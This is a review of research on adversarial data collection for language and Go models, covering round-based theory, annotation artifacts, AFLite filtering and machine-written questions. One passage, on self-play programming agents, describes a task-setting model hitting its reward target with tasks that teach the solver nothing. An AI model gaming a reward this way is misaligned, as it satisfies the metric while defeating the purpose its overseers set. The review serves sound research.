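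If training were perfect (ε = 0), three rounds would be enough. No model would repeat an earlier model's error, so at most one of the three could be wrong about any input, and their majority vote would always be correct.

### Why three rounds help

Real models do repeat some errors, but the mixing step limits how many. Suppose that ε is 0.1 and the starting data has the same distribution as *D*.

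The first model is wrong on at most 10% of inputs, and those errors make up half of the second model's training data. The second model gets at most 10% of its training data wrong, so even if every mistake falls in that half, it repeats at most 20% of the first model's errors. Both models are therefore wrong on the same input at most 2% of the time (20% of 10%).

The third model's training data has three equal parts, so it can repeat at most 30% of either earlier model's errors. The first and third models are therefore both wrong on at most 3% of inputs. The original inputs made up only half of the second model's training data, so it may be wrong on up to 20% of them, and the second and third models are both wrong on at most 6%.

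The vote fails only where at least two models are wrong, so its risk is at most

2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε².

Three rounds turn an error of ε into one of at most 11ε², so the vote is guaranteed to do better than the first model alone only if ε is below 1/11, or about 9%. If ε is 10%, the bound is 11%, which is worse than the first model's own error. For a model with 1% errors, the bound is 0.11%, a ninefold improvement.

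The guarantee also weakens if the starting data differs from the inputs that matter. The bound then has an extra term, 8ε*d*, where *d* measures the mismatch between the two distributions. If *d* is large, the bound is again proportional to ε, and three rounds may bring no improvement.

### Why further rounds carry no guarantee

Each model is allowed to get a small share of its training data wrong, and those errors can include the same inputs every time. Shirali and colleagues construct a case where every model is wrong on the same small core of inputs, plus a larger group that differs from model to model.

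With ε at 0.1, each model in their construction is wrong on 2.5% of inputs. The core makes up 5% of those errors, or 0.125% of all inputs (ε²/8). When writers report a model's errors, only 5% of the examples they return come from the core, so the next model can get the whole core wrong again and still stay under its 10% limit. The same is true of the model after that. Since every model misses the core, no weighting of their votes can fix it.

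Models can also forget corrections from earlier rounds. After 20 rounds with equal mixing, each earlier set of errors makes up less than a twentieth of the training data, so a new model could repeat all of an old model's mistakes and still meet its target. The construction relies on this forgetting to continue for any number of rounds.

Three rounds can bring the error down to the order of ε², but nobody can prove that more rounds will always bring it lower. This limit applies to the worst case, and further rounds may well help in a particular project.

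A more complicated design has a better guarantee. The organizers run three rounds, combine the three models by vote, and ask writers to find the vote's errors. They add these errors to the mix and run another three rounds, then do the same once more. A final vote among the three votes has an error on the order of ε³, or 0.1% in the example, again ignoring constants.

This design takes nine rounds. The constant in the proof is 543, so the bound improves on the three-round bound only when ε is below about 2%. Shirali and colleagues describe the design as hard to carry out, and adding another level would take 27 rounds.

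### How label noise takes over

The results so far assume that every input has a correct label and that a perfect model exists. Shirali and colleagues also consider what happens if some labels are random, for example because people disagree about the answer.

Suppose that 20% of inputs have random labels, with two possible answers. Any model will be wrong on half of these, or 10% of all inputs. If it is also wrong on another 10% of all inputs for ordinary reasons, half of the errors that writers report will come from randomly labeled inputs. The next training set is half original data, with 20% random labels, and half reported errors, with 50% random labels, so the share of random labels rises from 20% to 35% after one round.

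This problem gets worse as models improve, just as it does when researchers keep only the questions that fooled a model. If a model makes ordinary errors on only 1% of inputs, 55% of the next training set would have random labels. Here the noisy examples also stay in the training data and affect every later round. Shirali and colleagues conclude that models trained this way may do unexpectedly badly on inputs with clear answers.

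The theorem doesn't account for other people checking the examples. Wallace and colleagues discarded hypotheses that their workers couldn't agree on, so their training data should have contained far fewer disputable labels than the theorem assumes. The theorem applies more directly to projects that don't check their training examples, such as *Beat the AI*.

### Simulations without human writers

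To test whether the bad case occurs outside the theory, Shirali and colleagues simulated collection on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small images in ten classes, and on 50,000 examples from SNLI. They trained a model on each dataset and kept only the examples it got right, so they knew a perfect solution existed. They then trained a series of new models of the same kind, each time giving more weight to the examples that earlier models got wrong. They repeated the whole process 100 times for the images and 50 times for SNLI.

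The majority vote never reached zero error, however long the process ran. Runs that were doing well tended to continue that way, and bad runs didn't recover, which suggests that extra rounds couldn't make up for a poor start. The SNLI results fluctuated more from round to round.

The team also measured how closely each run resembled their worst case, by checking how often errors shared by two models were also errors of the majority vote. For the images, this resemblance after four rounds correlated at 0.46 with the final error after 25. For SNLI, resemblance after six rounds correlated at 0.68 with the final error after 20. The majority vote's error at the same early points predicted the final error poorly. A project could therefore have a low error after a few rounds and still end with a high one.

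The simulations are good evidence that the stall can occur without anyone arranging it, but weaker evidence of how often it occurs with human writers. The models were tiny, with 40,000 and 120,000 parameters. The simulations could also only give more weight to examples in a fixed pool, whereas a person can respond to a model's mistake by writing ten new variations on it.

### Do the theory and the experiment conflict?

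Wallace and colleagues found gains well beyond the third round, where the theory offers no guarantee. The two results are compatible because the theoretical one describes the worst case. It shows only that some sequence of models stops improving, so a particular sequence can still improve for 20 rounds.

A round in the theory is also very different from a round in the experiment. In the theory's ideal round, writers return everything that the model gets wrong, in the right proportions. In the experiment, they wrote 55 hypotheses per paragraph, many of which didn't fool the model. Even 20 such rounds might reveal less about a model's errors than one ideal round. The later gains may then simply come from writers finding errors that an ideal first round would have included.

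The error rates in the experiment were also far above the level at which the theory predicts a stall. Even if ε were 20%, the core of persistent errors would in the worst case be only 0.5% of inputs, while the best RoBERTa model in the experiment had a 15.6% error rate. The comparison is loose because the theory concerns a vote among models, while the experiment measured single models trained on all the data collected so far. Wallace and colleagues stopped at 20 rounds because accuracy on held-out examples was leveling off. That could be an early sign of the kind of stall that Shirali and colleagues describe, but the limits of the model would explain it equally well.

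Shirali and colleagues cite the 20-round study as evidence that adversarial collection doesn't necessarily improve performance or robustness. The study's results on HANS and MNLI fit this claim, but those on its main test don't. Their theory also doesn't explain the lack of gains on HANS and MNLI, because it concerns a model's remaining errors on the distribution that writers draw from, and those tests used other texts.

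### A later study with human writers

A search for later studies found only one in which people wrote adversarial examples over several rounds. Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, collected 10,996 German examples for hate speech detection. They retrained the model after each of four rounds and used a different method in every round:

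- In round 1, annotators wrote whatever they thought would fool the model.
- In round 2, they mostly checked machine translations of Vidgen and colleagues' English examples that the model had got wrong.
- In round 3, they checked newspaper sentences that the model had flagged as hateful, nearly all of them wrongly.
- In round 4, they mostly edited difficult examples from earlier rounds to reverse the label.

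After all four rounds, the model's macro F1 had risen by 18 to 20 points, both on held-out examples from the project and on the German version of HateCheck. Earlier rounds contributed more than later ones. Performance on ordinary test data from the web dropped slightly once the second round's examples were included. The study had no comparison group of annotators working without a model.

Goldzycher and colleagues then compared equal amounts of data from each round, adding 800 examples at a time to the original training data. The original data alone had given an accuracy of 76.8% on HateCheck.

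| Adversarial examples added | Change in HateCheck accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| 800 from round 1 (free writing) | +2.8 |
| 800 from round 2 (translations) | +1.2 |
| 800 from round 3 (newspaper sentences) | −2.1 |
| 800 from round 4 (edited examples) | +1.3 |
| 800 from all four rounds | +9.8 |
| All 7,701 training examples | +12.2 |

A mixture of 800 examples gave 80% of the benefit of the full set, which is almost ten times as large. This suggests later rounds help most when they add a new kind of example. Part of the mixture's advantage probably comes from a better balance of labels, since 74% of examples in the second round were hateful, compared with under 2% in the third. But the first and fourth rounds were fairly balanced, and on their own they helped much less than the mixture.

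The original model's main problem was false alarms. It correctly classified only 36% of neutral statements that mention a protected group, and training on the full adversarial dataset raised this to 94%. Training on the translated examples alone, most of which were hateful, increased false alarms. Repeatedly collecting the same kind of example could therefore make a model worse in one respect with every round, even as it gets better at catching the writers' examples.

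### What happens when machines attack and defend

Programs can produce many more games or questions per round than people can. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) ran nine rounds of attack and defense with KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Earlier researchers had found that a weak opponent could beat it by leading it to form a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest attacker, and the attacker then trained to beat the improved KataGo.

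The final version of KataGo won nearly all its games against the first eight attackers, but the ninth won 42% of games even when KataGo searched very deeply. The team also trained a new attacker separately, starting from an early version of the original one. This attacker used less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended KataGo, and it won 81% of games when KataGo searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level. It also won by capturing a ring. The different versions of the attack look much alike to people and are about equally easy for them to stop.

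KataGo had not forgotten how to stop earlier attacks, since its training data still included games from every previous round. It had learned to stop each version of the attack without learning a general defense. This differs from the forgetting in Shirali and colleagues' worst case, and is closer to the 20-round experiment, where training greatly improved performance on familiar paragraphs but not elsewhere. Go is a narrow game with unusual tactics, so the parallel with language is only suggestive. Still, Tseng and colleagues had expected robustness to be easy to achieve in Go, because KataGo is so strong and its opponents have a limited set of legal moves.

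Language models now also write training questions for each other in repeated rounds. In *Search Self-play* (2025), one model writes questions that another must answer by searching for information. Training both together worked better than training only the model that answers. Similarly, an updated adversary had an advantage over a fixed one in the 20-round study.

The gains don't continue indefinitely, though. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), which also trains search models on machine-written questions, most of the improvement came early. A second round added an average of 4.9% for the smaller model and 1.6% for the larger one. Later results depended on the model's size.

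Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning What to Practice* that without guidance, the answering model, or solver, can stop improving or even get worse from one round to the next. In their method, another model analyzes the solver's failures and identifies weaknesses for the next questions to target. With Qwen3-8B as the solver, this method averaged 72.3% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 67.8% for R-Zero, an unguided method. Training on difficult or unclear questions can also reinforce the solver's mistakes over the rounds, because the answer it gives most often to each new question is treated as correct. This resembles the label noise problem in Shirali and colleagues' theory.

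Progress can stop even if the adversary improves. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) analyzes a game in which one model sets programming tasks for another and is rewarded most when the solver succeeds at a certain rate. A sufficiently capable task-setter can hit that rate with tasks that teach the solver nothing useful, and progress then stops. Human writers who earn a bonus for fooling a model have a similar incentive. The paper suggests grounding the tasks firmly in real material and limiting how long the two models train against each other.

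## Does adversarial collection remove annotation artifacts or create new ones?

Adversarial collection does both. Annotators who try to fool a model leave fewer of the shortcuts found in ordinary datasets, although some of the improvement disappears when scores are compared with the appropriate guessing baseline. They also concentrate on what the model handles badly, which changes the mix of examples and can create new shortcuts.

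### How to measure what a hypothesis gives away

The usual way to measure artifacts in inference data is the hypothesis-only test, which counts how often a model picks the right label without seeing the premise. The score has to be compared with a baseline, since guessing also gets some answers right. With three equally common labels, guessing is right 33% of the time. If there are two labels and one covers 58% of the examples, always choosing it scores 58%. Only the part of the score above the baseline can come from artifacts.

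The result also depends on the classifier. Gururangan and colleagues scored 67% on SNLI with a classifier that looks only at single words and pairs of neighboring words, while Nie and colleagues reached 71.8% with a hypothesis-only RoBERTa. So a low score may just mean that the classifier was too simple to find the pattern.

A high score on a hypothesis-only test doesn't always come from patterns in how people write hypotheses. A model with some general knowledge can rule out the "supported" label for the claim that Ireland has only one job, because a passage is unlikely to support it. The test also misses shortcuts that involve both texts, such as calling a hypothesis supported whenever it repeats the premise's words.

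### Fewer shortcuts, but by how much?

In the 20-round study, Wallace and colleagues measured both kinds of shortcut in their three versions of the data. The table adds baselines derived from each label's share of the full datasets. "High-overlap" hypotheses share more than 90% of their words with the premise.

| | Ordinary | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-only accuracy | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
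| Accuracy of always choosing the more common label | 58.5% | 56.3% | 54.6% |
| Gain over guessing, in points | 16.9 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Supported, among high-overlap hypotheses | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |
| Supported, among all hypotheses | 41.5% | 43.7% | 45.4% |
| Difference, in points | 12.7 | 5.5 | 1.9 |

Hypothesis-only accuracy is about 6 points lower on the adversarial data than on the ordinary data, partly because the ordinary data's labels were less balanced, which made guessing the most common label more accurate. Measured relative to that guessing baseline, the updated-model data is only 1.8 points better than the ordinary data. That difference could easily be chance, since each version had only about 1,000 held-out hypotheses.

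Another way to adjust for the baseline is to measure the share of the guesser's mistakes that the classifier avoided. It avoided 41% of them on the ordinary data, 30% on the fixed-model data and 33% on the updated-model data. Adversarial collection therefore probably reduced artifacts modestly, and retraining the adversary after every round didn't reduce them further.

These scores reflect knowledge of the paragraphs as well as artifacts. All the hypotheses are about the same ten paragraphs, so a classifier that never sees a paragraph can still learn the facts in it from the labeled hypotheses.

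The word-overlap result is stronger when compared with the right baseline, the average rate of support. In the ordinary data, a hypothesis that repeated the premise's words was 12.7 percentage points more likely than average to be supported. In the updated-model data, it was only 1.9 points more likely, so word overlap was almost useless as a shortcut.

Wallace and colleagues also found more variety in the adversarial data, after cutting the three datasets to the same number of hypotheses. The updated-model data had about 4,300 different words and 25,600 different word pairs, compared with 4,000 and 23,300 in the ordinary data. However, its hypotheses were 20% longer (12.1 words on average, compared with 10.1), which might explain these gains by itself, since longer texts naturally contain more different words.

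A better measure of variety is how similar each hypothesis was to its closest match in the same dataset. The average similarity score was 39.5 for the updated-model data, 41.2 for the ordinary data and 41.9 for the fixed-model data, with lower scores meaning less similarity. Reused tricks may explain why the fixed-model data was no more varied than the ordinary data. The updated-model hypotheses were also harder to read, by about one US school grade.

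Hiding part of the input is less useful for testing SQuAD, because a model that sees only the question or only the passage does poorly. The main shortcut in SQuAD is matching the question's wording to the passage, so Bartolo and colleagues measured the longest sequence of words that each question shares with its passage. The average was 3.0 words for SQuAD, 2.2 for questions written against BiDAF, 2.1 against BERT and 2.0 against RoBERTa.

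A check of 100 questions from each dataset suggests that adversarial collection reduces close matches in wording between question and passage. The passage stated the answer in nearly the same words as the question for 57% of the SQuAD questions, but for only 8% of the questions that had beaten BiDAF. The share was 42% for Natural Questions, which come from real searches, so this kind of match isn't always a sign of lazy writing.

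The adversary model may not be the only reason workers copied fewer words from the paragraph. The page where they wrote their questions also warned them that the AI was smart and told them to avoid the paragraph's words. But SQuAD's workers had also been encouraged to use their own words, and they copied more without a model to reject their questions.

### What remains in Adversarial NLI

Nie and colleagues also ran the hypothesis-only test on Adversarial NLI. Each test set has equal numbers of the three labels, so guessing scores 33%. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy in percent. "All data" means SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and Adversarial NLI.

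| Test set | Hypothesis only, trained on SNLI and MNLI | Hypothesis only, trained on all data | Hypothesis and passage, trained on all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 33.1 | 49.7 | 73.8 |
| Round 2 | 29.4 | 46.3 | 48.9 |
| Round 3 | 32.2 | 42.8 | 44.4 |

The clues that work on SNLI and MNLI are useless on this test set, partly because the team chose only examples that had fooled a model trained on those two datasets. Such a model probably relies on those clues, so an example was less likely to fool it, and to get into the test, if the clues pointed to the right label.

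But a classifier that also trains on Adversarial NLI learns other clues. It beats guessing by 16 points in the first round, 13 in the second and 9 or 10 in the third, so the clues get weaker with each round. They are also much weaker than the clues in SNLI, where the same classifier beats guessing by about 37 points.

Adversarial NLI's training examples may contain more of the usual annotation artifacts than its test examples, since most of the training examples never fooled the model. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on Adversarial NLI alone scored 47% on SNLI and 52% to 55% on MNLI. Guessing would score about a third on either, so some of the writers' habits must be the same in all three datasets.

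Nie and colleagues suggest that one leftover clue is negation, which may be more common in contradictions. Numbers are probably another. For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), a linguist marked the kinds of reasoning a person would need to label each of the 3,200 development examples correctly. In the first round, 41% of the examples depended on numbers, but only about one in six of those were neutral, compared with a third of all examples. A classifier could therefore learn that a hypothesis with a number in it is probably not neutral. By the third round, nearly one in four of the number examples were neutral, so this clue had become less reliable, and hypothesis-only accuracy had also fallen.

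In the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, RoBERTa scored only 2.6 and 1.6 points higher with the passage than without it, differences small enough to be chance. Nie and colleagues considered two explanations, that the test was very hard or that the training data was poor. They rejected the second explanation because RoBERTa scored about 86% on MNLI after training on Adversarial NLI alone, and concluded that the test was too hard for the models of the time.

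That is probably right, but it doesn't rule out leftover clues. In the second round, RoBERTa beat guessing by 15.6 points with the passage and by 13.0 with only the hypothesis. In the third round, the figures were 11.1 and 9.5. The passage helped little, so most of the model's success in these rounds could have come from clues in the hypotheses.

The difficulty is also partly specific to RoBERTa, the type of model these examples had fooled. XLNet, another pretrained model, scored 48.3% on the third round when given the passage, 5.5 points more than the hypothesis-only RoBERTa. A model of that period could therefore make some use of the passages.

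A more recent audit also found weaker surface clues in Adversarial NLI than in ordinary inference data. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 datasets with a simple classifier that uses only six features of a text, covering negation, hedging, length and how often words repeat. The main measure is the probability that the classifier scores a random example of one label above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing. The classifier scored 0.641 on MNLI, 0.591 on SNLI and below 0.578 on Adversarial NLI.

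However, six features can't detect a habit like writing about numbers. They make SNLI look cleaner than MNLI, even though RoBERTa predicts labels from the hypothesis alone more accurately on SNLI. Namjoo and colleagues also tested their classifier on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, each with one true and one false answer. It picked the true answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They cite a 2025 study in which a language model that never saw the questions reached 83%, though it may have picked some of the true answers because it knew the facts. So the audit shows that Adversarial NLI lacks the crudest clues, but not that it is free of artifacts. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared artifacts in adversarial and ordinary examples written about the same texts.

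### Writing for the bonus

Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned people to write questions with or without a model as an adversary, so their experiment gives the best evidence of how an adversary changes what people write. The table shows counts of the first words of questions in three development sets of about 1,130 questions each.

| First word | Ordinary writers | Adversarial writers, random draw | Questions that fooled BERT |
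|---|---|---|---|
| What | 416 | 492 | 587 |
| Who | 220 | 182 | 159 |
| When | 148 | 103 | 50 |

Questions starting with "when" fell from 13% of the set to 4%. Nearly half of that drop came from writers asking different questions (from 148 to 103), and the rest came from keeping only the questions that fooled BERT (from 103 to 50). The results with ELECTRA were similar, with 223 questions about dates in the ordinary set, 157 in the random draw and 86 among the questions that fooled the model.

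Kaushik and colleagues attribute this to writers noticing that the models were already good at questions about dates and people. Writers earned a bonus for fooling the model, so they had little reason to keep asking about dates. Once they found a kind of question that fooled it, the quickest way to earn more was to write more of the same kind. The dataset then contains many examples of the adversary's weak spots.

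A few workers took this further and broke the instructions by asking about the text itself rather than its meaning. One asked for the number that was one digit less than the largest number in the passage. Checkers removed most of these questions, but some are still in the data.

The experiment provides less support for the idea that adversarial writers favor arithmetic. In samples of 100 questions each, 7 of the ordinary questions needed numerical reasoning, compared with 18 of those drawn at random from the questions written against BERT and 11 of those that fooled it. With ELECTRA, the counts were 10, 9 and 8, in the same order. Either BERT was unusually bad with numbers or the samples were too small to show much.

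*Beat the AI* has a similar skew. Bartolo and colleagues found fewer "when" and "how" questions than in SQuAD, more "which", "where" and "why" questions, and fewer answers that were dates, names or numbers. They think this is because models had become good at matching the type of answer to the question. If a passage contains only one date, a model can answer any "when" question about it by picking that date, without using much else in the passage.

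Dropping such questions removes a shortcut, but it also means the model is trained on few questions about dates, which real users ask.

The patterns that replace the old artifacts depend on the model that annotators are trying to fool. Bartolo and colleagues checked 100 questions from each dataset and found that 11 questions written against BiDAF required a comparison, but only 1 written against BERT and 3 written against RoBERTa did. An uneven mix like this isn't strictly an artifact, because knowing that a question requires a comparison doesn't reveal its answer. It becomes one when annotators often use a trick and it usually comes with the same label, as seems to have happened with numbers in Adversarial NLI.

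### Do later rounds correct the skew?

In principle, retraining the adversary should help, because old tricks stop paying. Williams and colleagues suggest that this happened with numbers in Adversarial NLI, and their figures seem to fit:

| Share of development examples | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on numbers | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Depends on dates | 27.4% | 24.3% | 7.1% |
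| Depends on word meanings (such as synonyms) | 16.0% | 20.2% | 26.4% |
| Depends on negation | 5.6% | 9.8% | 15.8% |
| More than one label is reasonable | 2.8% | 4.0% | 7.6% |

Nie and colleagues' original paper, which counted 500 examples per round, gives the share of third-round examples involving numbers as 10% in its table and 17% in its text. The table also lists 38% and 32% for the first two rounds and an average of 27%, which fits 10% and not 17%. The later count of 20.3% is better because it covers every development example and uses more detailed categories. All three figures show a large drop by the third round.

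But most of the drop probably comes from the change in sources, not from the adversary. Only the third round used sources other than Wikipedia, whose passages are often about people and begin with dates. Williams and colleagues found that numbers mattered in 39.7% of all Wikipedia examples, compared with 17.2% for news, 10.5% for how-to texts and 3.5% for fiction.

By these figures, about 873 of the 2,200 Wikipedia examples depended on numbers. The first two rounds account for 793 of them, which leaves about 80 of the third round's 200 Wikipedia examples, or 40%. Writers given a Wikipedia passage were therefore using numbers as often after two rounds of retraining as they had in the first round.

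The early increase in negation is better evidence for the proposed mechanism. Negation's share nearly doubled between the first two rounds, when all the passages still came from Wikipedia. By the second round, the adversary had also trained on FEVER, in which negation in a claim strongly predicts the label, according to earlier work that Namjoo and colleagues cite. Writers may have discovered that a negated hypothesis could mislead a model trained on such data, and so exploited FEVER's artifact while building the new dataset.

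The labels for the numbers and negation categories are also among the more reliable ones. A second expert labeled 200 examples, and agreement was about 0.7 for both categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was only 0.16 on whether an example needed reasoning from outside knowledge, so small changes in that category mean little.

The last row of the table points to a different problem. Examples with more than one reasonable label became almost three times as common. New kinds of text may again explain part of the increase, but writers who can no longer fool the model with a clear case also have an incentive to try a borderline one.

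### The habits of individual writers

A model can also learn how individual workers write. If one worker often uses "only" in contradictions, a model that recognizes that worker's style can use it to guess the label. The risk may be greater in adversarial collection, because workers have an incentive to repeat a trick that has fooled the model.

Nie and colleagues tested RoBERTa on examples by writers whose work was not in its training data. It scored 4 points lower on these examples than on the whole test set, a difference they call negligible. But the examples weren't harder to begin with, since RoBERTa trained without Adversarial NLI scored 33.7% on them and 32.8% on the whole test set. Training on Adversarial NLI therefore added only 16.0 points on the unfamiliar writers' examples, compared with 20.9 overall.

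Most of the benefit carried over to new writers, but nearly a quarter did not. BERT scored about 5 points lower on new writers than on the whole test set, and XLNet about 3 points lower, so the drop isn't specific to one model. The whole test set includes the new writers, so the gap between familiar and new writers must be somewhat larger.

The 20-round study has no such check. Its held-out hypotheses came from the same rounds as its training data, and so from many of the same people. Some of its hypothesis-only accuracy may therefore come from recognizing writers, in both the ordinary and adversarial versions.

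### Giving writers something to edit

Kaushik and colleagues propose giving workers an existing question and asking them to edit it until the model fails. The original question would then largely determine the topic, so workers couldn't drift as easily toward whatever the model is worst at. The breakers in Ettinger and colleagues' contest similarly made small changes to existing sentences.

Editing can also target artifacts directly. In an earlier project, Kaushik and other colleagues asked workers to change the premise or hypothesis of SNLI examples as little as possible so that a different label became correct. Most words then appear in both versions, under different labels, so they no longer help a classifier guess the label. The edits reduced the clues to the label in the hypotheses.

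It is less clear that editing examples produced better models. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found no improvement in generalization from edited data, whereas Kaushik and colleagues cite their own earlier experiments as evidence that it helps on out-of-domain tests. The 2020 paper also cites work by Khashabi and colleagues in which edited examples gave results similar to or worse than the same number of new ones when editing was no cheaper than writing new ones. One possible reason is that two nearly identical examples provide less variety than two unrelated ones. None of these editing experiments used an adversary model, so they don't directly test what Kaushik and colleagues propose.

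## Can filters or text generators take the place of human adversaries?

Neither filters nor text generators have replaced human adversaries so far. Filtering an existing dataset has improved out-of-domain results in natural language inference, but it worsened them in question answering and image classification, where the filter left little data. Training on machine-written questions has improved results on adversarial and out-of-domain tests, but the generator learned from adversarial questions written by people.

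### How AFLite decides what to remove

AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering) removes the examples whose labels are easiest to predict, on the assumption that these contain the most annotation artifacts. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it for a set of commonsense problems. AFLite works on any finished dataset and retrains only small classifiers, whereas an earlier filter had to generate surplus versions of each example and retrain a large model on every pass.

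Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it on several tasks. The procedure is:

1. Train a large model, such as RoBERTa, on a small sample of the data (10% for SNLI), then set that sample aside.
2. Run the model on all the other examples and store its internal representation of each one, which is a list of numbers.
3. Split these examples at random into a training part and a held-out part. Train a simple linear classifier to predict labels from the stored numbers, and record its predictions for the held-out part.
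4. Repeat this with many random splits. An example's predictability score is the share of its held-out predictions that were right.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, as long as their scores reach a set threshold.
6. Return to step 3 with the remaining examples. Stop when too few of them reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to its minimum size.

If an example is held out in 20 splits and the classifiers label it correctly in 19, its score is 95%. The classifiers never train on the examples they are scoring, so a high score means that the label can be predicted from patterns in the other examples. Repeating the process leaves a harder set of examples. RoBERTa correctly labeled 72.1% of what was left of SNLI after a single pass with one model, compared with 62.6% after the full procedure.

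AFLite can't distinguish examples that are easy because of a shortcut from those that are easy for legitimate reasons, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that it may remove both.

### Gains in natural language inference

Le Bras and colleagues used AFLite to cut SNLI from 550,000 training examples to 182,000. They then trained RoBERTa separately on the full set, the filtered third and a random third. The table shows accuracy in percent on some of their out-of-domain tests. In the three HANS tests, the hypothesis reuses the premise's words, copies an unbroken stretch of the premise, or copies a complete grammatical part of the premise.

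| Test | All of SNLI | Random third | Filtered third |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, same words | 88.4 | 56.6 | 94.1 |
| HANS, unbroken stretch | 28.2 | 19.6 | 46.3 |
| HANS, grammatical part | 21.7 | 13.8 | 38.5 |
| World knowledge and common sense | 51.8 | 56.4 | 53.9 |
| Stress tests, competence | 77.9 | 68.4 | 79.1 |
| Stress tests, noise | 79.8 | 78.6 | 79.5 |

A model trained on the filtered third scored clearly higher on HANS than one trained on the random third, and 6 to 18 points higher than one trained on the full dataset. But these scores cover only hypotheses that the premise doesn't support, so a model that had just become less likely to answer "supported" would also improve. On the other out-of-domain tests of this kind, the model trained on filtered data scored between 2.7 points lower and 2.1 points higher than the one trained on the full data, so most of the benefit is on HANS.

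The team also took the models trained on full and filtered SNLI and trained them further on each round of Adversarial NLI. Starting from filtered rather than full SNLI raised accuracy from 58.5% to 65.1% in the first round, from 48.3% to 49.1% in the second and from 50.1% to 52.8% in the third. This comparison didn't include a model trained first on a random third of SNLI.

The results were less favorable for images. Le Bras and colleagues used a filter to select 40% of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos, and tested on ImageNet-A, a set of photos that image classifiers tend to get wrong. Their best model scored 10.4% after training on the filtered photos, 8.5% after training on an equal number of random ones, and 20.6% after training on all of ImageNet. Filtering therefore beat random selection by 1.9 points but fell 10.2 points short of using the full dataset.

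### Losses in question answering and image classification

In *Generalized but not Robust?*, Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) filtered more aggressively, keeping only 10% of the training data. They trained BERT on Natural Questions and tested it on six other question-answering datasets. They also trained an image classifier on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and tested it on three sets of digits that look different, such as house numbers. The table gives exact-match scores for question answering and accuracy for digits.

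| Task | Same source, all data | Same source, filtered | Out of domain, all data | Out of domain, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 63.8 | 49.6 | 32.9 | 21.4 |
| Digits | 98.4 | 95.3 | 46.0 | 33.7 |

The losses were consistent. Scores fell on all six question-answering datasets and all three sets of digits.

However, most of the damage may come from training on only a tenth of the data. For digits, Gokhale and colleagues also compared filtered and random training sets of equal size, from 10% to 100% of the images. Models trained on random images did better by only about one point on average, though the gap may have been wider for the smallest sets. They report no such comparison for question answering, so the 11.5-point loss there could also come from having less data.

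AFLite needs a fixed set of labels, so Gokhale and colleagues used a variant of it to filter questions. They split the training data into ten parts, had models guess the answers in each part from the passage alone, and kept the questions for which the guesses overlapped least with the reference answer. They filtered the data only once, and this may have concentrated label noise, since a wrong reference answer is also hard to guess.

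Gokhale and colleagues also report better out-of-domain results for inference with AFLite, but 19 of the 20 out-of-domain scores they give for training on full and filtered SNLI are identical to those of Le Bras and colleagues. Those scores come from a model trained on a third of SNLI, not the tenth that Gokhale and colleagues describe. The evidence that filtering helps with inference therefore comes from one set of experiments.

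A theoretical result may explain why filtering helps in some cases and hurts in others. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) finds that keeping the hardest examples is close to the best rule when examples are plentiful relative to the number of input features, but that keeping the easy ones is better when examples are scarce. This fits the contrast between SNLI's 550,000 examples and MNIST's 10,000, though the tasks differ in many other ways.

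Real filters also have less information than the ones in such theories. In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025), an ideal judge can identify which examples lie close to the boundary between two labels, and in one version it also removes mislabeled examples. AFLite relies only on its classifiers' errors.

### Questions written by a machine

In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) tried to generate adversarial questions without more human writers. One model picked out likely answers in Wikipedia passages, and a second, BART, wrote a question for each. They trained BART on 10,000 SQuAD questions and the 30,000 human-written questions in AdversarialQA.

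Some of the questions didn't match their intended answers. In a hand check, 28 of 30 questions from this version of BART were valid, compared with 21 to 23 of 30 when BART was trained only on adversarial questions. With that training, it generated more complicated questions, which more often failed to match the intended answer.

To catch such mistakes, the team had six question-answering models answer every question. If at least five gave the intended answer, the team kept the question. If fewer did but at least two agreed with each other, their answer replaced the intended one. If no two agreed, the team discarded the question. The team then trained RoBERTa on the machine-written questions before training it on SQuAD and AdversarialQA.

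The table gives F1 on the three parts of AdversarialQA. The last column shows how often people could fool the finished model.

| Training data | Beat BiDAF | Beat BERT | Beat RoBERTa | Fooled by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 64.2 | 43.3 | 26.4 | 20.7% |
| SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 73.9 | 64.8 | 53.1 | 17.6% |
| The same, plus 315,000 machine-written questions | 76.0 | 68.3 | 58.0 | 8.8% |
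| The same, plus 1.5 million more | 76.2 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 12.3% |

The last column is the best evidence in the study, because the questions were new and aimed at the model under test. The team randomly assigned each question writer to one of the four models without telling them which. Writers earned $0.20 per question, plus a $0.50 bonus if it fooled the model and an expert confirmed it was valid. The error rate is an average over writers, so those who wrote many questions don't dominate it.

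Training on machine-written questions halved the rate at which people fooled the model, while adding AdversarialQA alone had lowered it by only 3 percentage points. Adding another 1.5 million questions, about passages from outside SQuAD, didn't lower it further.

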